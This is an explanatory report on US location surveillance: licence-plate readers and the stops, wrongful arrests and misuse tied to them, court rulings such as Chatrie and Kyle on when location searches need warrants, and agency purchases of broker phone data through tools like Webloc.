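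In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, October 2026), the ACLU's Jay Stanley collected cases of drivers whom police had stopped because of where they had been. The first is Grace Knowles, a Virginia woman in her twenties who was between jobs and driving around the country in September 2025. An officer stopped her on the way from New Orleans to Florida, said she had stayed in the left lane too long, and asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. She showed him a leaflet from a whiskey museum.

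The officer relaxed and told her that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He had doubted her story, which was true, because a gap in the cameras' coverage meant his system had no sightings of her car in New Orleans. He invited her into his car and showed her a map of the United States with circles where cameras had recorded her car, each linked to a photograph of her plate.

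Stanley calls this a pretextual stop: the police give a minor traffic offence as the reason and hide the real one. In another of his cases, a federal intelligence centre alerted Texas police to a man named Schott, an oilfield-supplies salesman who had driven from Houston to a small town and back the next day. The officer who stopped him claimed he had drifted over a lane line, but dashcam footage disproved this, and a jury later sided with Schott. The Border Patrol directed local police to stop a driver for a furniture-moving company about 100 miles from the Mexican border. The police found nothing illegal, but they arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, and seized the money.

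These cases are good evidence that police stop people for their travel patterns, but weaker evidence that AI chose the drivers. Knowles did not learn whose software the officer was using, and Stanley suggests only that she may have been caught up in the Border Patrol's programme. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) reports that the tip about Schott reached the sheriff's deputy through a WhatsApp group where state and federal officers discussed vehicles they found suspicious. A person may therefore have picked out the car. The cases also do not show how many such stops happen, though the Institute for Justice, which represented Schott, says the same county did the same to thousands of other drivers.

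The main problem is that traffickers, like the plotters in the earlier example, are rare, and good software would not solve that. Suppose a system monitors 10 million drivers, 1,000 of whom are traffickers. It flags 90 per cent of the traffickers and only 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Drivers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffickers | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |
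| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,890 | 9,899,110 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. For half the flags to be right, the system could flag only about one innocent driver in 11,000. That would be hard to achieve using travel patterns, because salespeople, removal drivers and people visiting distant relatives also make long, irregular journeys.

The same system would flag hardly any innocent drivers if a detective had already narrowed the search to, say, 50 cars matching a partial plate. So whether a pattern search is reasonable also depends on how many people the police apply it to and what they do to those it flags.

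Officers who act on flags may not notice how often the software is wrong. In the invented example, they would remember the 900 real discoveries they made. The officer who stopped Knowles told her about people his team had caught with large sums of money. To know how often the flags were wrong, he would also have needed to count the drivers he had let go.

### What police gain

Searching for a known car avoids most of this difficulty, and the case for plate readers is much stronger here. Police in Rantoul, Illinois, installed a dozen readers in June 2021. According to Flock Safety, the force promptly made arrests over a shooting on 4 July that had injured five people, and later used the data to identify a second suspect in 14 minutes. In Taylorville, also in Illinois, police entered a missing elderly person's car into the system, and sightings in neighbouring towns led to the person's safe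 return to their family. A recent sighting of a readable plate is among the best leads police can get, and an officer could not watch every road out of town.

Police can also use the records to reconstruct a journey. A sheriff's deputy in Oklahoma used more than 50 sightings over a month to trace one woman's trip towards California and back, and a search of her SUV turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. A federal judge suppressed the evidence in October 2026.

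It is harder to say how much crime the cameras prevent or solve overall, because most of the figures come from Flock, which sells the cameras. The company says its technology supported more than a million criminal investigations and incidents in 2025. "Supported" could mean that a search solved the case or that an officer ran one and found nothing useful. In a survey that Greenwood cites, more than 40 per cent of responding customers said that Flock had been involved in at least half of the stolen-car recoveries in their area. This suggests that the cameras help, but satisfied customers may have been more likely to respond, and police would have found some of those cars anyway.

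Flock also advertises an independent study on its website, under the headline that vehicle thefts fell 11 per cent after its cameras went live. Car theft rises and falls for many reasons, so the drop is persuasive only if thefts fell by less in similar places without new cameras. The individual cases show that plate readers sometimes help a great deal, but none of these numbers can show how often, or whether the police needed to keep everyone else's records to get the same result.

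### Wrongful arrests

A crash on Interstate 4 in Florida killed three people on the night of 4 October 2025, and the driver who caused it fled. Witnesses described a maroon Dodge Durango. A Flock camera about three miles back along the road had photographed a black Durango two minutes before the crash. The car belonged to Lindsey Isaacs, who was 23.

According to Tech Times UK's *Police Used Flock Camera Footage to Jail Innocent Woman for 13 Days* (2026), the highway patrol impounded the car, although Isaacs pointed out that it had no damage. In April 2026 prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, including three counts of vehicular homicide. She spent 13 days in jail, the first several in solitary confinement. A specialist team then confirmed that her car had no meaningful crash damage, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May. They have since charged another driver, who has not been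 convicted.

Investigators had reason to doubt their theory from the start. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) notes that they had found red or maroon paint on another car in the crash and that a witness had given them a partial plate number that did not match Isaacs's.

Flock replied that its cameras provide leads and "do not identify perpetrators, determine guilt, or make arrest decisions". It added that Isaacs herself calls the Flock evidence exculpatory in her lawsuit against two highway patrol troopers. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the times alone could not rule her out. A car covers three miles in two minutes at 90 miles an hour, and R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) reports that the Durango in the crash was going faster than 100. Her lawyer's analysis concluded that she had already passed the crash site, but the published times are too approximate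 to check this. The sighting was a fair reason to look at her car, which should have been enough to end the matter.

R Street, a think tank that wants limits on plate readers rather than a ban, blames investigators for trusting the computer over their own common sense. Isaacs also blamed the police when a reporter asked whether the fault lay with the cameras or with the way police interpreted them. Ten days later she told a Senate hearing that the technology was "dangerous", according to WFTV's *Lindsey Isaacs calls license plate readers dangerous at Senate subcommittee* (2026). She can reasonably hold both views, because without the camera investigators would have had no particular reason to suspect a woman with an undamaged black car.

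Other mistakes begin earlier in the process. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists two motoring journalists whom police stopped because the plates on their Range Rover test cars had been misread, one of them after days of tracking. Officers in Colorado repeatedly pulled over a man because someone had put his plate on a hot list by mistake. Better recognition software would have helped the journalists, but not the man in Colorado or Isaacs, because the cameras had read their plates correctly.

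### Officers who misuse the system

Police have also reportedly used plate readers to stalk romantic interests dozens of times in recent years, according to an Institute for Justice finding cited by Marlow. The institute's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents of errors and misconduct with plate readers. DiRienzo's *Senate hearing targets Flock Safety as officers face misuse charges* (2026) reports that some officers were facing misuse charges when the Senate held its hearing in September 2026.

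The dozens of known cases of misuse are few compared with the 15,000 searches a day in San Jose's records alone, but they include only officers who were caught. An officer who looks up a former girlfriend's car can give the same vague reason as one looking for a burglar.

Searches for immigration enforcement raise a different problem, because the officers may be doing what their superiors want. Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, describes local officers running national searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A town can therefore buy cameras to find stolen cars and end up helping with deportations that its residents oppose. Others see nothing wrong with local police helping federal officers enforce federal law. The dispute is partly about immigration policy, but residents on either side could object that nobody consulted them about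 this use of the cameras.

Police also used Flock's national search to try to track a Texas woman who had had an abortion, according to Stanley (2026) in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*. Sharing data across states lets police run such searches even on cameras whose owners would never have agreed to them.

In its legal defence, Flock doesn't discuss stalking, immigration or abortion searches. On misuse in general, it says that agencies own their data and set their own rules, and that the system permanently records every search and the reason given for it. Robles (2026) reports in *Flock camera systems receive bipartisan scrutiny from senators* that Senator Josh Hawley criticised this reliance on customers to police themselves at the September hearing, which Flock's chief executive declined to attend.

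### Do the safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is to delete records sooner. Retention periods have varied enormously:

| Place | How long police could keep an ordinary plate record |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes, under state law |
| Norfolk, Virginia | 21 days |
| San Jose, California | 30 days; previously one year |
| Vermont | 18 months, under state law |
| New York State | At least two years, in the database used for the Chevrolet search |

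San Jose paid Flock an extra $300 per camera to keep records for a year. The city's own privacy officer called that "excessive", and the council cut the period to 30 days after public criticism. Nobody can now search the database for where Ruth was last winter, but a month of records is still enough to show four weekly visits to a clinic, and Vermont's 18 months would cover a whole course of treatment. Officers can also download search results, and those copies remain after Flock clears its database.

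Limits on sharing have proved easier to evade. California law forbids agencies to share plate data with agencies outside the state, and San Jose's policy prohibits using the cameras for immigration enforcement. But the complaint cites 20 cases in which California agencies reportedly searched the city's data for federal agencies, whose officers did not need accounts of their own. More than a dozen other searches listed ICE or a related agency. California's Supreme Court is considering a case on the state's plate-data law. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Get Flock Cameras Out of Your Community*, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, say a lower court's new requirement would undermine that law.

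San Jose also banned cameras near places of worship and clinics that perform abortions. The police then concluded that they did not have to move any cameras. The plaintiffs say the city achieved this by defining the protected places, and the word "near", very narrowly.

Audit logs helped bring these searches to light, but they are much worse at preventing them. Spending one minute reviewing each search of San Jose's records would take about 250 hours a day. The city could probably check its own officers, who run some 800 searches a day, but it depends on nearly 300 other customers to check theirs. The logs are also only as informative as what officers enter. The EFF found entries including "LMAO", "IDK" and "asdfg" in the box where officers give their reason for a search, so they can search without giving a real one. 404 Media has also reported on this box, and its article *Hackers Stole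 Flock’s Camera Software, Revealing How the Company Tracks Cars* (Cox, 2026) describes how a group copied nearly everything stored in a stolen camera.

A department could ask for a case number and have a supervisor approve any search that covers other states. San Jose requires no advance approval, and more than 1,000 of its police employees can search. Most courts have so far not required a warrant, although the Oklahoma ruling did.

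A stricter design would check each plate against the hot list and immediately delete it if there was no match. New Hampshire's three-minute rule comes close to this. In San Jose, the stricter design would have deleted more than 99 per cent of the pictures taken in 2024 and still produced every hot-list alert. Nobody could stalk an ex-partner through old records, and most pattern flagging would be impossible. But police could no longer search those records either, and they often learn which car they want only after the crime. The design also wouldn't have helped the man in Colorado, because his plate was on the hot list.

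One compromise is to keep records for a few days, long enough to investigate a shooting but too short to reveal many routines. Bystanders would still be open to mistakes like the one that jailed Isaacs. Police searched for her car soon after the crash, so only better investigation would have protected her.

Some cities have given up on such rules and cancelled their contracts. The ACLU published a model law with strict limits in February 2026, but by September Marlow was telling senators that a ban would protect privacy best. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress unveiled a bill called the No FLOCK Act that month. Stanley warns cities against simply changing supplier, because Flock's competitors sell similar systems. ICE was already using plate data from one of them, Motorola, in 2019. Cancelling a contract removes only the city's own cameras. Ruth's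 car would still pass cameras in the next town and at Home Depot, and her local police might still be able to search their data.

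## When a location search needs a warrant: the Chatrie, Norfolk and Kyle rulings

American courts have usually let police search plate-reader records without a warrant, because anyone can see a car on a public road. Since 2018, the U.S. Supreme Court has been much stricter about phone location records. Judges now disagree about whether a month of plate-reader records is more like an officer noticing a passing car or a phone logging its owner's movements.

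### Carpenter and the seven-day line

The stricter view began with a case about a string of robberies at Radio Shack electronics shops. Police suspected Timothy Carpenter and, without getting a warrant, ordered phone companies to hand over his cell-site records. Phone companies create these time-stamped records whenever a phone connects to one of their towers. Carpenter's records placed him near the robberies when they happened.

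In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the police had conducted a search. The decision built on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. Five justices in *Jones* agreed that such tracking intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. Before GPS trackers existed, following someone for weeks was so expensive that police rarely did it, and drivers could reasonably assume that nobody was recording everywhere they went.

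Phone records reveal more than a tracker on a car because people take their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. A tracker also records nothing until police attach it, whereas phone companies already hold records on all their customers, so police can decide after the event whose past movements to trace.

The Court held only that getting seven days of these records was a search. It left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant.

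### The geofence in Midlothian

That question came back to the Court in a case that began with a robbery. On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Witnesses and security cameras showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could find out nothing more. On 14 June they applied for a geofence warrant against Google, whose Location History feature logged the movements of the more than 500 million people worldwide who had turned it on.

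Google and law enforcement had worked out a three-step procedure for these warrants, in which Google withheld names until the police had narrowed the list.

| Step | What Google gave the police | Time covered | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations within 150 metres of the credit union, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | | 3 |

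One of the three names was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it. Police later found nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller, and Chatrie confessed.

The procedure worked, but it also gave the police location data on 18 other people. The warrant included a promise that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", but no criteria for choosing whom to examine more closely. The officers first asked for fuller data on all 19 users and cut the number only because Google insisted. Of the nine they settled on, three had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

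Chatrie asked the trial court to exclude the location data. The judge agreed that the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under an exception for officers who rely on a warrant in good faith. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit decided that the police had not conducted a search. The full court then reheard the case and split 7 to 7 on that question.

### Why two hours of data counted

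On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treats Google's data as a more invasive version of the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Google's data placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, an area roughly 250 to 8,000 times smaller. Tower records logged Carpenter's position 101 times a day on average, whereas Location History records a position about every two minutes, or 720 times a day.

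Kagan added that Location History belongs to the user in a way that tower records do not. Few people know that tower records exist, but Google's users look up where they ate two weeks ago and can correct the entries. Kagan compared Location History to private emails and photographs, which are also stored on a company's servers.

The government hardly disputed any of this. It mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. It relied on *United States v. Knotts*, the 1983 case about drivers on public roads, in which officers followed a car for hours with the help of a radio beeper.

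Kagan answered that a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. Police can also start from a place and ask who attended a gun show or a political rally there. The Court had also never made the Fourth Amendment depend on how much the police learned. In the 1967 wiretap case that produced the modern privacy test, the police had recorded only 18 minutes of calls.

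Kagan's most persuasive answer is that a time limit restricts officers very little when they can search Google's log in hindsight. Officers who tail a suspect for two hours must choose those hours in advance and may see nothing useful. With Google's log, they can wait until they know when the crime happened and then take the two hours that matter, and the whole log stays available for the next request. Kagan also asked how a limit of, say, six hours would work, and whether an officer could take one six-hour block, skip half an hour and then request another.

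The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so whether they need a warrant cannot depend on what the search turns up.

### Did Chatrie share his location with Google?

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect his location. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court had refused to apply the doctrine to cell tower records, because they reveal so much and because nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. But Location History was optional, and the government estimated that only a third of Google's account holders used it, which suggested that the rest managed without it.

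Kagan thought this misrepresented the choice. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not mention in the prompt how often it would record their location or that police might obtain the records. The estimate of a third also appeared to include millions of account holders in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

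She objected more broadly that almost everything on a smartphone requires opting in somehow, including sending an email or saving a calendar entry. If opting in were enough to lose constitutional protection, people would keep that protection only if they never used the phones they carried. The government's lawyer had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent of active account holders had turned the feature on. If protection depended on that share, neither users nor police could know in advance whether an app's data was protected, and the answer might change with the app's popularity.

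### The justices who disagreed

Justice Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but wanted a different test. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "papers, and effects", so he would have asked whether the log was Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and his agreement with Google called it his information. Google was storing it for him, as a valet holds a driver's keys. Gorsuch also asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long. Under the majority's reasoning, the difference is that no officer could have tailed all 19 people before anyone knew there would be a robbery.

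Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further than the majority and held at least the second and third steps unconstitutional. At those steps, officers obtained more data and then names without having to convince a judge they had good reason to investigate those particular people.

Justice Alito argues in dissent that the third-party doctrine covered the case. In his view, *Carpenter* concerned long records that people could not avoid creating, while Chatrie had chosen to use a service and the police had asked about a short visit to a public place. Alito expects the decision to extend well beyond location data, and asks whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Justice Barrett does not dispute *Carpenter*, but agrees with Alito that Chatrie could not expect privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily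 disclosed to Google.

Bank records are the hardest example for the majority. A year of card payments can reveal which clinic and church a person goes to, and living without a card is difficult. Yet the Court left its 1976 ruling on bank customers in place.

### What the ruling left undecided

The Court did not decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to examine whether each of the warrant's three steps was specific enough and rested on probable cause. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether the officers acted in good faith. Alito complained that the ruling would make no difference to Chatrie, since the officers had obtained a magistrate's permission.

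The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that the good-faith exception will almost certainly defeat Chatrie. It adds that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all, because they must show good reason to search many people's records when most of those people merely happened to be nearby. Similar doubts apply to warrants requiring Google to identify who typed a particular search term. In an emergency, police may still be able to demand location data without a warrant.

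### Google's change to its storage

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, before the Court ruled, it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. Google told the Court that it could therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

Google's move to keeping location logs on users' phones ended the practice more thoroughly than the ruling could have. A geofence search needs one database of many people's movements, which police can search by place and time. If each phone keeps only its owner's log, police can still get a warrant to read the log on a suspect's phone, but they must already know whose phone they want. If Google had made the change before 2019, Chatrie might never have been caught.

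Alito thought this made the case pointless, because the Court was ruling on an obsolete procedure. But the Court's reasoning also applies to other companies that keep location data. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose app can collect a customer's precise location and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep it. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received geofence warrants too, though Google is the only company known to have complied. Agencies can also buy location data, and whether *Chatrie* applies to those purchases is a separate dispute.

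Google could also reverse its change by returning the logs to its servers, and police would then need the warrants that *Chatrie* requires.

### Tower dumps in Mississippi

Phone companies can't easily make the same change, because their own towers create the records. Police use these records for tower dumps, which are lists of all the phones that connected to a tower during a set period. Investigators can compare the lists from several crime scenes and look for a number that keeps appearing. In 2025 federal agents used a tower dump to identify a man accused of a string of gun-shop robberies in Pennsylvania.

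In February 2025, FBI agents asked a magistrate judge for four tower-dump warrants to investigate violent crimes around Jackson, Mississippi. The magistrate refused, and federal district judge Carlton Reeves upheld the refusal on 5 August 2026. According to the legal newsletter Court Watch, Reeves cited *Chatrie* thirteen times and concluded that "tower dumps are per se unconstitutional". He reasoned that the agents would obtain the records of countless people, most of whom were only passing by.

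This goes much further than *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who demand location data are conducting a search and so normally need a warrant. Reeves held that no warrant can authorise a tower dump. He had support from the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, which had struck down geofence warrants before *Chatrie*. The magistrate had relied on that decision.

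A complete ban, unlike a warrant requirement, would prevent investigators with a series of shootings and no suspect from using a tower dump even if a judge thought their reasons excellent and the time window was very short. On the other hand, a tower can serve far more people than the 19 in Chatrie's geofence. Senator Ron Wyden told Court Watch that tower dumps collect data on tens of thousands of innocent people. When Court Watch reported the ruling, the Justice Department still had to decide whether to appeal.

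### Norfolk: 176 cameras and no search

Plate readers raise a different legal question from phones. The third-party doctrine matters much less, because a camera photographs drivers in public and they don't hand their movements to a company in return for a service. The dispute is whether enough photographs, stored together, can intrude on privacy even though no single photograph does.

Before 2026, courts had nearly always ruled that police didn't need a warrant, often in cases with few photographs. *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog's extract from a federal ruling in Ohio, lists the numbers in earlier cases. One involved two images, another three locations, and another about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks. In the larger cases, police had 106 results over four and a half months, and 2,500 results from one Flock query, the most the system would return. The Ohio judge warned that evidence from such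 powerful systems was "at risk in the absence of a warrant", but admitted the evidence in this case. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, apparently the same case, the judge from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult".

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its entire network of 176 Flock cameras, a broader challenge than contesting evidence in a criminal trial. In about four months, the cameras had recorded one of them 475 times and the other 325. The federal government filed a statement supporting the city.

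Their lawyers came from the Institute for Justice, which later sued San Jose. In a December 2025 brief, the Institute for Justice (2025) argued that police do not need to record all of a person's movements, because they can work out what happened in the gaps. Suppose one camera records Ruth's car on the road to the clinic at 8:26 and another records it leaving at 9:44. Neither camera recorded her parking, but an officer who sees the same pattern every Tuesday can make a good guess that she went to the clinic. The Fourth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in 2021 about an aircraft that filmed Baltimore.

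In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the claim in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. He took his test from *Carpenter*, which had protected "the whole of" a person's physical movements. He concluded that the cameras did not capture the whole of drivers' movements, because they recorded cars only at fixed places on public roads and did not follow drivers constantly.

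### Kyle: 50 sightings and a search

In May 2026, Tulsa County sheriff's deputy Freddie Alaniz noticed a car with California plates. He looked it up in Flock's national database and found about 50 sightings in several states over the previous month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, ran more Flock searches and questioned her about where she had been. Then he searched the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

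Accounts differ on whether Alaniz searched Flock's database before or after seeing Kyle commit a traffic violation. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reports that he saw Kyle change lanes without signalling and then searched the plate. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still* (2026) reports that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons before he had seen any violation. Meza (2026), in *Oklahoma federal judge rules Tulsa County deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated*, also puts the search first, but describes this as an allegation. If Reason is right, Alaniz entered a false reason in Flock's audit log. The order matters less to the constitutional question, because a missed signal might justify stopping a car without giving an officer probable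 cause to examine a month of its movements.

On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that Alaniz had needed a warrant and excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones, but objected that police could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time" and use the results for any purpose. She described this as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". She held this view even though the car was on public roads, reasoning that phones "also move in public places where people can see you".

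The law professor Andrew Ferguson told Smalley that this was the first time a court had required a warrant for any plate-reader search. The ruling does not bind other judges. The day after Hill's decision, a California judge dismissed a suit that challenged San Jose's cameras under the state constitution, an outcome Reason describes as much more typical. Flock also pointed to recent Oklahoma rulings that reached the opposite conclusion from Hill's.

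### What each court counted

The number of sightings can't explain why Norfolk won and Tulsa County's deputy lost.

| Case | Source of the records | Period | Location points | Points per day | Did the court find a search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell towers | 7 days | About 700 | 101 | Yes |
| *Norfolk* (January 2026) | Plate readers | About 4 months | 475 and 325 | About 4 and 3 | No |
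| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Google | 2 hours | About 60 | 720 | Yes |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | Plate readers | About 1 month | About 50 | Fewer than 2 | Yes |

The totals for *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are estimates based on the usual rate of recording. The seven days for *Carpenter* are the period the Court based its rule on, although one phone company handed over 127 days of records.

Norfolk's cameras recorded each plaintiff more often than Flock's national network recorded Kyle, even after accounting for deleted records. Virginia limits storage of plate records to 21 days. At the rates in the table, a search covering 21 days would find about 80 sightings of one plaintiff and nearly 60 of the other.

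Davis compared the cameras' records with everything the plaintiffs did and found the records incomplete. Hill gave more weight to the fact that the system recorded every passing car and let an officer without any real suspicion search a month of travel on demand.

The judges also had different questions to decide. Schmidt and Arrington wanted Davis to rule against a whole city's camera network, while Hill had to judge a single search, in which an officer used cameras in several states to trace one woman's travels. A judge could accept Norfolk's network, with its alerts for stolen cars, and still find that Alaniz should have asked a magistrate for a warrant first.

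The third difference is that *Chatrie* came out between the two rulings, five months after Davis's and three months before Hill's. Davis had asked whether the cameras captured the whole of someone's movements. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court found that the police had conducted a search even though they took only two hours of data. That makes it harder to defend a database search on the ground that its results are incomplete, and Hill cited the decision repeatedly.

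### Two readings of Chatrie

Flock maintains that *Chatrie* helps it. Goldsticker (2026), who runs the company's litigation, sets out its case in *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Means for ALPR Technology*. He points out that Google's log was continuous, precise enough to identify a floor of a building, and practically unlimited in length. It also tracked people into homes and doctors' offices. Plate readers take occasional pictures of vehicles on public roads, which Flock calls "discrete, point-in-time observations".

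The opinion gives this reading some support. Explaining why the 1983 beeper case did not help the government, Kagan wrote that its limit to public roads had been crucial. But she also set that case aside for other reasons, including how primitive the beeper was. She also relied on *Jones*, where five justices objected to tracking a car even though it was in public. Goldsticker does not discuss *Jones*, which is the closest Supreme Court case to a plate-reader search.

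Goldsticker also mentions Virginia's 21-day limit as a safeguard that Google's log lacked. The limit is a real restriction, but 21 days is three times the period that *Carpenter* protected.

The Institute for Justice draws the opposite lesson. Robert Frommer, who directs its Fourth Amendment project, told Smalley that the Court had given judges a way to separate traditional policing from modern tools, and that "it fits to a T" when applied to plate readers. That is too strong. Plate readers, like Google's log, let police look up anyone's past locations with almost no effort. But they are far less precise, they don't follow people indoors, and they aren't a diary that drivers keep for their own use.

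### Does the distinction between fixed points and tracking survive?

Most courts still distinguish continuous tracking from scattered sightings, but the reasoning for doing so is now weaker. No system in these cases was continuous. Carpenter's phone company recorded his location about once every 14 minutes on average, and Google recorded Chatrie's every two minutes. A car that passes a camera four times a day is recorded much less often, but that will change as cities and shops install more cameras. If the rule depends on gaps between sightings, the same search could be lawful in a town with 20 cameras and unlawful in one with 2,000. Police and drivers would have no obvious way to tell whether a particular search was lawful.

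The difference between public roads and private rooms is more durable. Even with more cameras, plate readers couldn't show which floor of the medical building Ruth visited, or that she was the person who went in. Courts that want to keep allowing these searches will probably rely on this difference, and will then have to decide how much weight to give to what police can infer from the roads.

Hill's approach also has a weakness. She objected to tracking over "an extended period", which suggests that an officer could look up a car's last few hours without a warrant. But the Supreme Court had just refused to exempt short periods of phone data from the warrant requirement, partly because nobody could say where the limit should be. An appeals court might therefore decide that every search of past sightings needs a warrant, or that none does. The best support for Hill's distinction is *Jones*,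 because drivers expect strangers to notice them on a particular road but not to compile a month of their journeys.

If other courts follow Hill, police will still have uses for plate readers. Her reasoning does not obviously apply to stolen-car alerts, which involve no search of a car's past movements. Detectives investigating a shooting who have a partial plate could often show probable cause, and in an emergency they might not need a warrant. But officers such as Alaniz, who are curious about a car from another state, could not search the database. Nor could most of the officers who now run thousands of routine searches a day, unless they persuaded a judge to issue a warrant. Experts told Smalley that the system would become significantly less valuable to police.

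The Norfolk plaintiffs' appeal was pending in early October 2026 before the Fourth Circuit, which split evenly over Chatrie and must now decide whether the warrant in that case was valid. As of 7 October, Oklahoma authorities had not said whether they would appeal Hill's decision. An appeal there would go to the Tenth Circuit, so drivers in Virginia and Oklahoma could face opposite rules until the Supreme Court takes a plate-reader case.

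## US agencies' purchases of phone location and internet records

Google can no longer search its users' location logs for the police, but companies that gather locations from other apps sell similar searches to government agencies. Federal agencies have bought phone data for years and maintain that they don't need a warrant to do so. *Chatrie* made that position harder to defend but did not decide whether these purchases require a warrant, and Congress has not banned them.

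### From a weather app to a broker

Ruth's weather app can reveal her location in two ways. One is through a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that an app maker gets from another company. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes how data brokers pay app makers to include their kits. A kit can collect the phone's location whenever the app has permission to, in some cases even when the app isn't open.

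The other way is through the auctions that sell advertising space. Before an advert appears, details about the phone and its user go out to dozens or hundreds of firms, which have a fraction of a second to bid. Firms that lose the auction still receive the data and can keep it. An average European's details go out a few hundred times a day, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

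An invented record from Ruth's morning at the clinic might contain the following:

| Field | Ruth's record |
|---|---|
| Advertising identifier | 5f0c-77a2-91be |
| Time | Tuesday, 8:41 a.m. |
| Location | Coordinates inside the medical building |
| App | The weather app |
| Device | Phone model, operating system, language |

The advertising identifier makes the record valuable because different apps on the phone report the same one, so a broker can combine a record from the weather app with one from a game. The record doesn't contain Ruth's name, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has said that these identifiers "offer no anonymity in the marketplace". Many businesses link them to names, addresses and telephone numbers.

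Apple has made it harder for apps to track iPhone users, and Google has done the same for Android to a much lesser extent. Data collectors have responded by focusing on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. Even without a phone's exact position, a broker can estimate which city it is in from its IP address.

Ruth's record may then pass through several companies. The FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics, a large broker, got data from suppliers that had obtained it from other suppliers. Its subsidiary Venntel sold phone locations to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ICE. A buyer at the end of such a chain would struggle to find out what Ruth thought she was agreeing to when she tapped "allow".

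### What Webloc and Tangles can do

ICE has bought Webloc, a tool for searching this kind of data. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the American company Penlink has sold it since the two firms merged in 2023. Citizen Lab worked out how it operates, mainly from contract documents and a leaked sales proposal dated between 2021 and 2023. These documents describe records from up to 500 million devices worldwide, going back three years, with new data arriving every four to 24 hours.

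An analyst using Webloc can draw a boundary around a place and list the phones inside it. This is the same kind of search that police in Midlothian ran through Google, but it is done without a warrant, and no company insists that the analyst shorten the list. Webloc can also list phones that visited two different places, show which phones' owners may know each other, and send an alert when a phone appears somewhere new.

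For a single phone, Webloc can display past movements and a heat map of where it usually is during the day and at night. The sales proposal said analysts could deduce a person's home and workplace from this map, and called identifying the person behind the device vital. An analyst who searched Ruth's clinic could therefore find her advertising identifier, then use the heat map to find her house.

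Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, which searches social media and other websites. Given a name, an email address, a phone number or a photograph of a face, Tangles can find the person's accounts and analyse their posts, friends, interests and the events they attend. Its sources have included Facebook, the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo. Webloc can find the house where a phone is kept overnight, and Tangles can then build a profile of whoever lives there.

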